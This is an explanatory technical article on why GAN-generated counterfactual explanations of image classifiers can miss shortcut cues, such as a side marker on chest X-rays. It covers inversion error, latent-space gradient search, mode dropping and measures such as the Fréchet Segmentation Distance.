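# Shortcuts that GAN counterfactual explanations cannot show

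## How a GAN is used to explain an image classifier

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that scores a picture for some category, such as "pneumonia". Inspecting the network rarely reveals why a picture got its score. One way to find out is to alter the picture until the classifier gives a different answer, then look at what changed. The altered picture is called a *counterfactual image*. Since the late 2010s, many researchers have made these images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a neural network that learns to draw new pictures resembling a given collection. A GAN can only show changes that it can draw, so it may miss something the classifier depends on.

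Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Radiographers mark the side of the body with a metal letter on the detector, and the letter appears mostly on X-rays of very ill patients, who were X-rayed in bed. The trained classifier gives some weight to cloudy lungs and more to the letter. An auditor wants to know what the classifier relies on, and has a GAN that draws lungs and ribs well but turns letters into a grey blur. The GAN draws one patient's X-ray twice, once as it is and once altered so that the classifier's answer switches from "pneumonia" to "healthy". The lungs are clearer in the second image, but the blur is the same in both, so the auditor reasonably concludes that the classifier relies on the lungs.

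The example is invented, but its parts have precedents. A prototype COVID-19 classifier in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2023) relied heavily on a letter "R". *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) describes a network in which side markers were particularly influential, though its task was to recognise the hospital, not the disease. *Diffusion Probabilistic Models beat GANs on Medical Images* (2022) lists blurred letters among the signs that chest X-rays were synthetic. However, the GAN that Segal, Rubin and colleagues trained in *Evaluating the Clinical Realism of Synthetic Chest X-Rays* (2020) did draw side tags and the words "PORTABLE" and "AP", sometimes twice or on the wrong kind of film. It largely left out pacemakers, ECG leads and catheters. The letter in the example stands for whatever a particular generator doesn't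 draw.

### The classifier, the generator and the latent code

The classifier assigns an image $x$ a score $f(x)$, usually between 0 and 1, and labels the image "pneumonia" when the score exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. A *cue* is any property of an image that changes this score, whether or not a person can see it. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier's makers want it to detect. In the example, cloudy lungs and the letter are both cues, but only the letter is a shortcut.

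A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The *generator* $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The *discriminator* $D$ receives real and generated images and estimates, for each, the probability that it is real. Both train on one formula:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training the discriminator raises this quantity by pushing its estimates towards 1 for real images and towards 0 for generated ones. Training the generator lowers it by producing images that the discriminator scores as real. The formula does not include the classifier or require the generator to reproduce any particular photograph. A small detail such as a letter affects the generator's training only to the extent that its absence from generated images helps the discriminator tell them from real ones.

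After training, the generator produces an image from the list of numbers $z$, called the *latent code*. StyleGAN, a widely used family of GANs, has a latent code of 512 numbers, while a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains roughly 200,000 (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025, *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*).

The generator's *range* is the set of all images it can produce from the latent codes it is allowed to use. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the range, written $g(Z)$, as a smooth, low-dimensional surface in the space of possible images. The literature often calls this surface "the data manifold". That name can be misleading because it suggests that every realistic image lies on the surface, when the surface contains only the images this generator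 learned to produce.

The photograph to be explained did not come from the generator, so it has no known latent code. *Inversion* is the search for the code whose generated image is closest to the photograph, and that image is called the *reconstruction*. One method is to train an encoder, another network that predicts the code from the photograph in a single pass. The other is to start from some code and adjust it for each photograph separately, reducing a measure of the difference between the photograph and the generated image. This measure often combines a pixel-by-pixel comparison with a comparison of the activations that the two images produce in a pre-trained network. Neither method guarantees an exact match. *Near Perfect GAN Inversion* (2022) points out that the generator stays fixed during the search and may have no code that produces the photograph.

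### From photograph to counterfactual

Goldwasser and Hooker give about the plainest version of the procedure. Inversion supplies a starting code $z_0$ for the photograph. The generator draws the image for that code and the classifier scores it. The program then computes the gradient of the score with respect to the code, which gives, for each number in the code, how fast and in which direction the score would move if that number changed slightly. To raise the score, it takes a small step along the gradient,

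$$z \leftarrow z + \eta \, \nabla_z f(G(z)),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. To lower the score, it steps the other way. It draws, scores and steps again until the score reaches a target, and the last image drawn is the counterfactual.

In their experiments on celebrity faces, Goldwasser and Hooker aimed for a score of 0.75 when the original image scored below 0.5, and for 0.25 otherwise, which carries the image well past the 0.5 threshold. The intermediate images can also be informative. In a handwritten digit example that used a variational autoencoder, a different kind of generator, a 6 that the classifier had mistaken for a 0 gradually grew a longer stroke at its top left.

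The viewer then compares a "before" picture with an "after" picture. The "before" can be either the photograph or its reconstruction. If it is the photograph, the difference between the two pictures includes both the change that flipped the classifier and everything that inversion lost. The letter disappears, and the viewer cannot tell whether this is due to the classifier or the GAN. If it is the reconstruction, the difference comes only from the search, but the letter is missing from both pictures.

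Written as an optimisation, the search in the pneumonia example is

$$\min_z \; \lVert z - z_0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z)) < 0.5.$$

The method looks for the smallest change to the latent code that makes the classifier assign the generated image to a different class. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) states the general problem with one more condition, that the altered image lie on the data manifold. Searching over latent codes builds this condition in, because $G(z)$ is in the generator's range for every allowed $z$.

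Few programs solve the problem in exactly this form. A common approach, which goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), minimises a weighted sum of two terms, one penalising failure to reach the desired answer and the other penalising distance from the original. Somebody has to choose the weight. Goldwasser and Hooker drop the distance term and rely on starting at $z_0$ and stopping as soon as the score reaches the target. Distance in the code only roughly measures the change a person sees. The generator stretches the latent space unevenly, as Zaher and colleagues stress, so equal steps in the code can produce very unequal changes in the picture.

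Some GAN methods do not need a separate search for each image. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) sorts GAN methods into four families. One is conditional GANs, whose generator takes in the photograph and the desired label and produces the altered image directly. Another is modifications of StyleGAN such as StylEx, which uses the classifier in training the generator. The families differ a good deal in what they can draw, but in all of them a generator produces the changes shown.

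### What a counterfactual adds to a heatmap

The usual alternative is a heatmap, which colours each part of the image by its influence on the score. According to *RoentMod* (2026), the colours typically represent how much the score would change if the pixel value changed. A heatmap can therefore mark the heart on an X-ray without showing whether its size, outline or brightness drove the score, whereas a counterfactual can show the heart growing. In *Towards disease-aware image editing of chest X-rays*, Saboo, Dierkes and colleagues (2021) shifted latent codes to enlarge the hearts in X-rays of healthy patients, though their purpose was editing, not explanation. According to Bender and colleagues, other techniques may also miss changes in colour and image quality.

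The method is perhaps most useful for explaining texture. Pneumonia shows up on an X-ray mostly as opacity in the lungs, and a heatmap that highlights the lungs shows little about opacity. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared counterfactual X-rays with two kinds of heatmap in a study of people without medical training. Participants who saw the counterfactuals understood the classifier better, were more satisfied and trusted it more. More trust is welcome only when the explanation is right, and the auditor in the opening example would also have trusted the pneumonia classifier more.

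Auditors also want such images because accuracy on the test data looks fine when those data contain the same shortcut as the training data. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports that counterfactuals exposed reliance on shortcuts that accuracy had missed. The researchers intervened on a variable they already suspected. An auditor who doesn't yet suspect a particular cue depends on the search to find it, and the search can only find cues within the GAN's range.

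### Why the search stays within the range

Adjusting the pixels directly would be simpler than using a GAN, but it can produce an *adversarial example*, a picture that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different answer from the classifier. The picture has about 200,000 values, so a program can shift each by an amount too small to see and let the effects on the score add up. An adversarial example meets the formal definition of a counterfactual, since the change is small and the answer flips. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* called adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name" and said that further research was needed before counterfactuals could reliably explain decisions about natural images.

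The standard remedy for adversarial examples is to search over latent codes. A generator that has learned to generate plausible lungs should have no code for the same lungs under an arbitrary pattern of faint speckle, so the search has to change something else, though not always something a person can recognise. Zaher and colleagues and Bender and colleagues warn that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, and that a flexible generator can produce them. Zaher and colleagues respond by measuring distance with the internal features of networks that resist such perturbations, which penalises changes that affect an ordinary classifier but are barely visible.

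The restriction can also hide what the classifier uses. A generator that cannot draw arbitrary speckle may also be unable to draw the speckle that one scanner leaves on every film, which may be what the classifier relies on. Free pixel edits make poor explanations, but they could have changed the letter.

### Three ways to miss a cue

A *miss* is a case in which the classifier uses a shortcut and the explanation does not show it. The generator may be unable to draw the cue, the inversion or search may never reach a code that produces it, or the cue may change in the pictures without the viewer noticing. These causes look identical to an auditor, so attributing a miss to the generator requires ruling out the other two first.

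Viewers often overlook changes in counterfactual images. In the user study *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), the counterfactuals contained a slight change in background colour. Twenty-nine participants said they saw no change in the background, and 21 said they saw one. The generator was an invertible network, not a GAN. The background was irrelevant to the classifier, so missing the change did not matter. Had the background been a shortcut, those 29 participants would have missed it even though the images showed it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) accordingly requires that the changes not be too subtle.

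Researchers can check the change by measuring it instead of judging it by eye. The user study used a separate network, which measured a change of 0.045 in the background and 0.662 in the position of the legs, a feature that did matter. Goldwasser and Hooker train small models to score attributes such as lipstick or glasses before and after the change. Such measurements cover only the attributes that somebody thought to list. In one of their counterfactuals for a gender classifier, a person's hair became short, but the scores did not reflect this because hair length was not on the list.

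Failures of the search are harder to spot. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues observed in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) that existing methods tend to change the obvious attribute. To explain a smile classifier, for example, they add or remove a smile. If hair colour also affects the score, it stays hidden, because changing the smile is enough to flip the answer and the search stops there. Their own method, which uses a variational autoencoder, holds the most influential parts of the code fixed and searches the rest, which reveals less obvious cues. Bender and colleagues do something similar by blocking changes used in an earlier counterfactual.

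A search can also get stuck. When Segal and colleagues looked for codes that would produce a given disease, the search often plateaued and failed, and success depended on a lucky starting point. Their classifier took smaller images than the generator drew. Using a classifier trained on larger images made the search faster and much more reliable, even though the generator had not changed. In general, if a cue appears after the auditor changes the starting code or the search settings, the generator could already draw it.

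Inversion needs a control, such as the one in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), which ran the same inversion on photographs and on images that the GAN itself produced. The inversion reconstructed the GAN's own images almost perfectly, but lost objects and styles from the photographs. Since the method finds the code when one certainly exists, the generator is probably the cause of the missing objects. This inference could be wrong, because an unusual photograph may have a code that is harder to find than those of typical generated images. It is weaker still when an encoder does the inverting, because an encoder makes a single guess, which can fail where a longer search would succeed. Saboo and colleagues' encoder inverted synthetic X-rays faithfully but produced only "organ-level reconstructions" of real ones, and that result alone does not settle whether the encoder or the generator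 was the cause.

*In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) shows reconstructions of a man with a letter on his hat and a woman with earrings, in which both the letter and the earrings are inaccurate. The method searches only for codes in the region where later editing works well. The generator may have no code for that letter, or it may have one outside the region, and an unrestricted search would be needed to tell which.

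## How a cue drops out of the explanation

A cue can drop out of a GAN explanation at two points. Inversion may replace the photograph with a reconstruction that lacks the cue, and the search that follows may be unable to put it back. A made-up classifier, simple enough to work out by hand, shows how each failure affects the explanation.

### A worked example

Suppose the pneumonia classifier computes

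$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{marker} + 3 \times \text{opacity}$$

and answers "pneumonia" when the score is above 1. The marker is 1 if the metal letter is on the film and 0 if it isn't. Opacity runs from 0 for clear lungs to 1 for completely white ones. The generator can draw any opacity but no marker. The formula and all the numbers are an illustration, and the scores can exceed 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

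One patient's photograph has the marker and an opacity of 0.5, so it scores 3.5. Inversion finds a code that reproduces the lungs but not the marker, so the score drops to 1.5. The search then lowers the opacity to one third, where the score reaches the threshold.

| Image | Marker | Opacity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Reconstruction | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 1/3 | 1.0 |
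| Photograph with the same opacity edit | 1 | 1/3 | 3.0 |

The score falls by 2.5 from the photograph to the counterfactual. The loss of the marker, before the search began, accounts for 2.0 of this, or 80%. A viewer who compares the reconstruction with the counterfactual sees only slightly clearer lungs. Neither picture would change if the marker's weight were 200, or zero, because every image the program scores after inversion has a marker value of 0. The viewer therefore cannot tell from these pictures whether the classifier depends heavily on the marker or ignores it.

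Published methods use different "before" pictures. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) explained chest X-ray classifiers with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and redraws it. They compared the counterfactual with the autoencoder's reconstruction of the scan, so in the example their map of changes would show only the lungs. In *ACAT*, Fontanella, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) also used an autoencoder but compared the counterfactual with the original scan. Their map would mark the missing letter, but also a missing name tag that the classifier had never used.

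### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers who restore images from incomplete data call this loss *representation error*, the distance between an image and the nearest image in the generator's range. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, recovered images from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of pixel values. They searched for the code whose image best matched the measurements. For a common type of network and enough random measurements, they proved that, with high probability,

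$$\lVert G(\hat z) - x \rVert \le 6 \min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert + 3 \lVert \eta \rVert + 2\epsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the true image, $\hat z$ the code that the search found, $\eta$ the noise in the measurements and $\epsilon$ the amount by which the search fell short of the best fit. Cleaner measurements reduce the noise term and a better search reduces $\epsilon$. The first term is a minimum distance that depends only on the generator and the image, and no search can bring the error below it.

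Inverting a photograph is the special case in which every pixel is known. Bora and colleagues tried this with a GAN that generated small celebrity faces from 100 numbers, and the average squared error was 0.020 per pixel, compared with about 0.028 when they had only 500 measurements of an image containing 12,288 values. Knowing every pixel removed less than a third of the error. On handwritten digits, where they used a variational autoencoder, a standard method with no generator overtook theirs given enough measurements, because its output was not limited to images the generator could produce. Their estimates assume that the search works as well on real photographs as it did on the generator's own images, which it recovered almost perfectly.

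*Generator Surgery for Compressed Sensing* (2021) likewise found that representation error was the largest part of the total error. Representation error is also the first term in the error bound of *One-bit Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (2025), although the error in that paper's experiments fell to about zero. Those experiments used sparse vectors, which are lists of numbers that are mostly zero, and a generator can learn these far more completely than it can learn X-rays.

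Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, give several reasons why an image may lie outside a GAN's range. The latent code may have an unsuitable number of dimensions, the GAN may suffer from mode dropping, or the training set may be unrepresentative. The discriminator makes the last problem worse because it penalises images unlike those in the training set. Their GANs were trained on celebrity faces, few of which had beards or glasses. When one GAN reconstructed a bearded man with glasses from partial measurements, it removed the beard and glasses. Another failed completely on darker skin tones and accessories. An auditor who borrows a GAN trained on another hospital's X-rays runs the same risk, because the letter the classifier learned from may rarely appear in those X-rays. Invertible generators have no representation error by design,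 but they usually need more computing, according to *Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* (2022).

Average error per pixel is a poor measure of whether a reconstruction kept a cue. A letter 20 pixels square covers 0.6% of a 256 by 256 picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, losing the letter adds at most 0.006 to the mean squared error, yet in the example it removes more than half of the classifier's score. Comparing the classifier's scores for the original and the reconstruction is more informative. Cohen and colleagues found that their reconstructions lowered predictions by 0.12 on average for images labelled with the disease.

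### Why the search does not bring the cue back

The search moves the code along the gradient of the score. By the chain rule, that gradient is

$$\nabla_z f(G(z)) = J(z)^{\top} \, \nabla_x f(x), \qquad x = G(z).$$

The last factor, the pixel gradient, measures how the score responds to a small change in each pixel. $J(z)$ is the generator's Jacobian, a table with one row for every pixel value and one column for every number in the code. Each column holds the pixel changes that result from slightly increasing that number. Multiplying by the transpose takes the dot product of the pixel gradient with each column. If a pattern affects the score but is orthogonal to every column, its dot products are all zero, so it contributes nothing to the step.

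In the example, let $a$ be the pixel gradient of the marker value and $b$ that of opacity, so the classifier's pixel gradient is $2a + 3b$. Suppose that one number in the code controls opacity one for one and leaves the marker alone. Its column $c$ then satisfies $a \cdot c = 0$ and $b \cdot c = 1$, and the corresponding entry of the code gradient is

$$c \cdot (2a + 3b) = 2 \times 0 + 3 \times 1 = 3.$$

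The marker's weight is multiplied by zero, so its size makes no difference.

A StyleGAN generator with a 512-number code can change any one image in at most 512 independent directions out of roughly 200,000, because its Jacobian has only 512 columns. Most of the other directions produce the speckle seen in adversarial examples, so removing them is useful. Bender and colleagues suppress the part of the gradient that does not follow the data manifold by passing the gradient through a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. On a synthetic dataset, 96.1% of their flips also worked on a second network trained to imitate the classifier, compared with 41.4% without this filtering. But the same filtering can remove a real cue. Cohen and colleagues, whose method uses the same gradient with an autoencoder, warn that an insufficiently expressive decoder cannot correctly represent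 the features the classifier uses.

Cues that the generator draws only faintly also suffer. To a first approximation, one step of size $\eta$ changes the picture by

$$\Delta x \approx \eta \, J J^{\top} \nabla_x f,$$

so the Jacobian enters twice. Take two separate patterns that affect the score equally per unit of pixel change, and suppose that a small change in the code produces one of them at a tenth of the strength of the other. The fainter one then changes by only a hundredth as much. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) proposes steps that allow for the uneven geometry of the latent space. The simplest correction of this kind replaces $J J^{\top}$ with $J (J^{\top} J)^{-1} J^{\top}$, which removes the uneven weighting. Any pattern orthogonal to all the columns still vanishes.

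This result is local. It applies only to small steps from one code, because the range is curved and the Jacobian changes from place to place. Bora and colleagues point out that the range of a typical network isn't even smooth and can intersect itself. Suppose a different generator draws the letter only when opacity is above 0.8, because the letter appears mostly on the films of very ill patients. At an opacity of 0.5, no small step produces a letter, and a search that lowers the opacity moves further from the codes that produce one. A search that started from a sicker patient might find it. A zero gradient at one code therefore does not prove that the generator cannot draw the cue. To prove that, the auditor would have to show that the cue stays the same throughout the range.

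### Trying the edit on the photograph

There is a fairly simple check for what inversion lost. Take the change that the explanation displays, which is the counterfactual $G(z')$ minus the reconstruction $G(z_0)$, and add it to the photograph:

$$x' = x + G(z') - G(z_0).$$

In the example, the photograph's opacity falls to one third, but the letter stays. The score is 3.0 and the answer is still "pneumonia", so the explanation does not flip the real image's classification. Even clearing the lungs completely would leave a score of 2.0.

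The same formula is also the counterfactual plus the residual, $x - G(z_0)$, so the check puts back everything that inversion lost. If the answer then returns to "pneumonia", something in the residual probably affects it, although the check does not identify what.

This conclusion is only probable because pasting an edit can introduce artifacts that affect the classifier's score. If the reconstruction has a rib a few pixels away from its position in the photograph, pasting in a change to that rib leaves a faint second edge. The classifier may never have trained on anything similar, so its score could move either way, and the edge might cause either a failed flip or a successful one. One control is to paste in a change of similar size where it shouldn't matter, such as the shoulder, and check whether the score stays the same.

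Bender and colleagues build something like this check into the search. At every step, their method resets parts of the altered picture to the original pixels, mainly to keep the changes few and easy to read. If the letter lay in one of those parts, it would be back each time the classifier scored the picture. The search in the example would then fail, since changing the opacity cannot bring the score below 2.0, and the auditor would learn more from this failure than from the original success.

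For a patient with the letter and an opacity of 0.2, the photograph scores 2.6 and the reconstruction 0.6, so the classifier's answer has changed to "healthy" before any search. A program that stops at the threshold returns the reconstruction unaltered, and the viewer gets two identical pictures. A program that sets its target from the reconstruction's score searches in the wrong direction. It raises the opacity until the answer becomes "pneumonia", which was already the classifier's answer for the photograph.

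Discarding such images as failed inversions, as researchers might reasonably do, would bias the sample. It would remove the cases in which the shortcut matters most, because the marker alone determines the answer at any opacity up to one third.

### What a successful flip proves

In the first patient's case, the flip proves that lowering the opacity from 0.5 to one third is enough to change the classifier's answer on the generated image, so the classifier does respond to opacity. But the pasted edit showed that a change can be sufficient on an image without the marker and insufficient on the photograph. Finding one sufficient change also doesn't show how many other cues the classifier uses.

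For the same reason, a high flip rate (the share of images for which a method finds a counterfactual) is weak evidence that the method shows every cue. The generator in the example could flip every reconstruction by changing opacity without ever showing the letter. Some flips may also reveal little about the classifier. When Bender and colleagues tested FastDiME, a diffusion method, on a hair colour classifier, it flipped 75% of the images. Only 52.3% of those flips also worked on the network imitating the classifier, which suggests that many of the others relied on quirks of the classifier's own weights.

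A minor cue can even look like the main one. If a healthy patient's film has no letter and an opacity of 0.1, a search that aims for "pneumonia" but cannot add the letter must raise the opacity until the opacity times its weight exceeds 1. This happens just above one third if the weight is 3, but at about 0.83, where the lungs are nearly white, if the weight is only 1.2. So the less the classifier depends on opacity, the more the lungs must change. The viewer sees severe pneumonia develop and the classifier respond to it, so the classifier looks sound, even though adding the letter to the real film would have changed its answer without any change to the lungs.

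A graph of the score against opacity would help, because a shallow slope shows that the cue has little weight, but the graph couldn't show how much weight the letter has. Explanations can also leave out a cue for reasons other than the limits of what a generator can draw. Bender and colleagues found that, on some datasets, existing diffusion methods systematically changed a secondary feature and neglected the dominant one.

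It is less clear how often such pictures mislead experts. Cohen and colleagues showed two radiologists 240 predictions, half of them wrong, with ordinary heatmaps and with their own animated counterfactuals. The counterfactuals raised confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 on a five-point scale. Confidence in false positives did not change significantly, though the researchers had expected it to fall, and they raised a concern about overconfidence. One radiologist came to suspect a shortcut in which the classifier sometimes reported a collapsed lung because the patient had a chest tube, but the feedback does not link this suspicion to either kind of explanation. A study with two readers provides little evidence of how often a shortcut would escape notice.

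### Removing a cue on purpose

To protect classifiers from adversarial examples, *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses inversion to remove the faint added noise, which counts as a cue. The method inverts each incoming image and gives the classifier the reconstruction instead. The GAN was trained only on clean images, so its range should contain little of the noise.

One of the classifiers tested by Samangouei and colleagues identified 99.7% of clean handwritten digits correctly. An attack that used the classifier's own gradient cut this to 21.7%, and reconstructing the images by inversion brought it back to 98.8%. On pictures of clothing, the figures were 93.4%, 10.2% and 87.9%. Inversion can thus remove a pattern that had controlled most of the classifier's answers. In another test on clothing, where the attacker worked from a substitute classifier, accuracy after inversion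 was only 37% to 61%. Samangouei and colleagues attributed the lower figures on clothing to very strong noise.

The comparison with shortcuts is imperfect because adversarial noise was absent from the GAN's training images, whereas a hospital's letter may appear in them. In theory, a GAN with enough capacity and ideal training would reproduce legitimate images almost exactly, including their shortcuts. The defence shows that inversion can remove a cue the GAN never trained on, but not how much of a shortcut would survive if it was in the training images.

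In the defense that Samangouei and colleagues tested, accuracy under attack fell again after a certain number of search steps, because the closer fit retained some of the noise. An auditor who wants to keep cues should therefore usually run the inversion for longer than a defender would. Samangouei and colleagues also tried to detect attacks from the distance between an image and its reconstruction. This worked well for strong noise but poorly for very weak noise, so a small distance does not guarantee that inversion kept every cue.

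Defense-GAN failed as a defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that the generator's range contains adversarial examples, which even a perfect inversion would leave unchanged. Defense-GAN's inversion was imperfect and altered some of these images, so the paper developed a second attack, which succeeded 45% of the time on handwritten digits. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) also got around Defense-GAN, by searching the generator's range for damaging images, and proposed training classifiers on such images instead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes Defense-GAN as broken. These attacks succeeded with patterns that the generator could produce, and they do not restore the noise that inversion removes.

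## Mode dropping and truncation

A GAN's pictures may lack a cue because the generator never learned to draw it, even though it appears in the training images. This is called *mode dropping*. They may also lack it because the program doesn't use the latent codes that would produce it. The usual reason is *truncation*, a setting that keeps codes near the average so that images look more typical and vary less. An auditor can often undo truncation by changing one number, but fixing mode dropping requires a different generator.

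### Why training tolerates omissions

In the GAN training formula, the term for real images, $\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)]$, does not involve the generator, so the generator learns only from the discriminator's estimates for generated images. If the generator produces a distorted letter, the discriminator can reject that image, and the resulting gradient changes the letter. If it produces no letters, the gradient has no letter to correct, and the omission only makes the discriminator rate films without letters as slightly less likely to be real.

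The size of this effect follows from the formula for an ideal discriminator, which Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, take from the original GAN paper:

$$D(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + p_G(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ and $p_G(x)$ measure how common the image $x$ is among real and generated images. Suppose that 5% of real films carry the letter, and that the generator produces perfect films but never includes the letter. The discriminator's estimate for a generated film is then 0.95/1.95, or 0.487, compared with 0.5 for a faultless generator. Its estimate for a film with a distorted letter is 0, because no real film has one.

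Most GANs use a variant of the formula in which the generator maximises $\log D(G(z))$, because the original version often gives it too weak a gradient. With an ideal discriminator, according to Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, this variant minimises the following quantity, known as the reverse KL divergence, minus a bounded term:

$$\sum_x p_G(x) \log \frac{p_G(x)}{p(x)}$$

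Images that the generator never produces have $p_G(x) = 0$ and add nothing to the sum. In the example, leaving out the letter makes the sum only $\log(1/0.95)$, or about 0.05. If 5% of the generator's output were instead images that make up a millionth of the real ones, the sum would be about 0.49, nearly ten times as much, and it would grow without limit as those images became rarer among the real ones. The original formula corresponds to a symmetric measure, so this imbalance comes from the variant.

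Li and Malik warn against taking such results too literally. The results assume that training has access to the full distribution of real images, and the reverse divergence is not defined for a finite training set. The results explain a tendency to omit images, but can't be used to predict how much a particular GAN will omit. Li and Malik contrast GANs with models trained by maximum likelihood, which maximizes the product of the probability densities a model assigns to the training images. A density near zero for any one image sharply lowers the product, so these models can't omit images that are hard to generate.

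Real discriminators are also limited in size, and Arora and colleagues showed that a limited discriminator can fail to detect a severe lack of variety. A network with a fixed number of parameters can compute only a limited range of meaningfully different functions, so if a random sample of real images is large enough, each network's average output on the sample will be nearly the same as its average on all real images. No discriminator of that size could then reliably distinguish a generator that produced only the sampled images from one that produced the full range. Arora and Zhang (2017) state in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* that, for a discriminator of size $n$, training can come within $\epsilon$ of its optimum while the generator produces only on the order of $n \log n / \epsilon^2$ different images.

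Arora and Zhang used the birthday paradox to test whether this happens in practice. A random sample of about $\sqrt{N}$ items from $N$ equally likely ones will probably contain a duplicate, so squaring the batch size at which duplicates appear gives a rough count of the images a GAN can produce. A program selected the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and the researchers checked them by eye. For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN trained on celebrity faces, a batch of about 400 contained a near-duplicate at least half the time. This suggests about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 photographs in the dataset. Another GAN needed a batch of 1,000, which suggests about a million. In what the researchers called a crude first test, variety grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off. The birthday method can underestimate variety, because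 a GAN that can produce many faces will still repeat itself early if it produces a few of them far too often.

The proof explains a general lack of variety better than it explains the loss of a common object. About 5% of a random sample of real films would still carry the letter, so a generator that reproduced the sample would keep the letter, though it would lack many unusual combinations of anatomy and equipment. Something else must explain why a GAN omits an object that appeared thousands of times in training.

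### Randomness, labels and small datasets

One possible cause of mode dropping is the randomness of training. At each step, a GAN normally trains on a small random batch of photographs, paired with freshly drawn latent codes. In *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training*, Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020) removed most of this randomness without changing the objective. They used 12,800 images from each of three datasets, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels where necessary. They kept the latent codes fixed and varied the batch size. To measure mode dropping, they found the generated image nearest to each of 200 real ones and averaged the pixel differences on a scale of 0 to 255.

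For faces, the average difference was 6.57 with batches of 3,200 and 32.57 with batches of 50. Adding noise to the codes at the larger batch size raised the difference to 33.9. The pattern was the same for photographs of animals and vehicles, and weaker for house numbers. Yazici and colleagues concluded that mode dropping results mainly from how the objective is optimised, contrary to the common view that the objective itself causes it. They suggest that, late in training, the random error in each batch exceeds the remaining difference between real and generated images, so the discriminator relies on superficial differences.

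The result is compatible with the proof of Arora and colleagues, which shows only that the objective permits omissions. It is less encouraging for auditors than it looks, because the generators with little mode dropping had memorised their training images. An auditor needs a generator that can reproduce cues in new photographs, which the experiment didn't test. Yazici and colleagues describe a trade-off between generalisation and mode dropping. Their measure also rises when generated images are less accurate, so some of the increase at small batch sizes may not be mode dropping.

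Dividing the training images into groups also helps, because the discriminator then checks each group separately, which makes a missing group easier to detect. In *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this on images that combine three handwritten digits, one per colour channel, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. An ordinary GAN produced about 133 combinations and a GAN with random group labels produced 240. GANs that used the true labels, or grouped images by the discriminator's own features, produced all 1,000.

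Newer GANs can pass this test without labels. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) reports that its own design produces all 1,000 combinations and StyleGAN2 produces 940. But the digits fill the picture, and each of the ten is common in every channel. A letter in the corner of one film in twenty is a harder case, so a perfect score on this test is weak evidence that a GAN would reproduce it.

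Small datasets make mode dropping worse, and hospital collections are often small. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, trained StyleGAN2 on faces and scored it by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the averages and covariances of a pre-trained network's features for real and generated images. Lower scores are better. The FID was 18.4 with 19,451 training images and 184 with 1,127. Making controlled random changes to the training images lowered the second score to 16.7. With only 119 images, the same technique gave a fairly good score of 37.7, but mode collapse was still visible in the samples. FID combines realism and variety in one number, so an auditor cannot use it to identify which objects are missing.

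### The objects that GANs leave out

In 2019, *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* measured the missing objects directly. The researchers took 10,000 generated bedrooms and 10,000 real ones and ran all of them through a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 336 object classes. They added up the area of each class in each image and compared the two collections with a formula of the same form as FID, which they called the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

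$$\text{FSD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

The vectors $\mu_g$ and $\mu_t$ hold the average area of each class in the generated and real images. The covariance matrices $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_t$ describe how much the areas vary and which objects tend to appear together. A distance of zero means the two sets of statistics match exactly.

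| Images compared with real bedrooms | FSD | Examples of objects with too little area |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 | Beds, curtains, cushions |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 | People, cushions, carpets, lamps |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 | Doors, wardrobes, people |
| A second sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 | |

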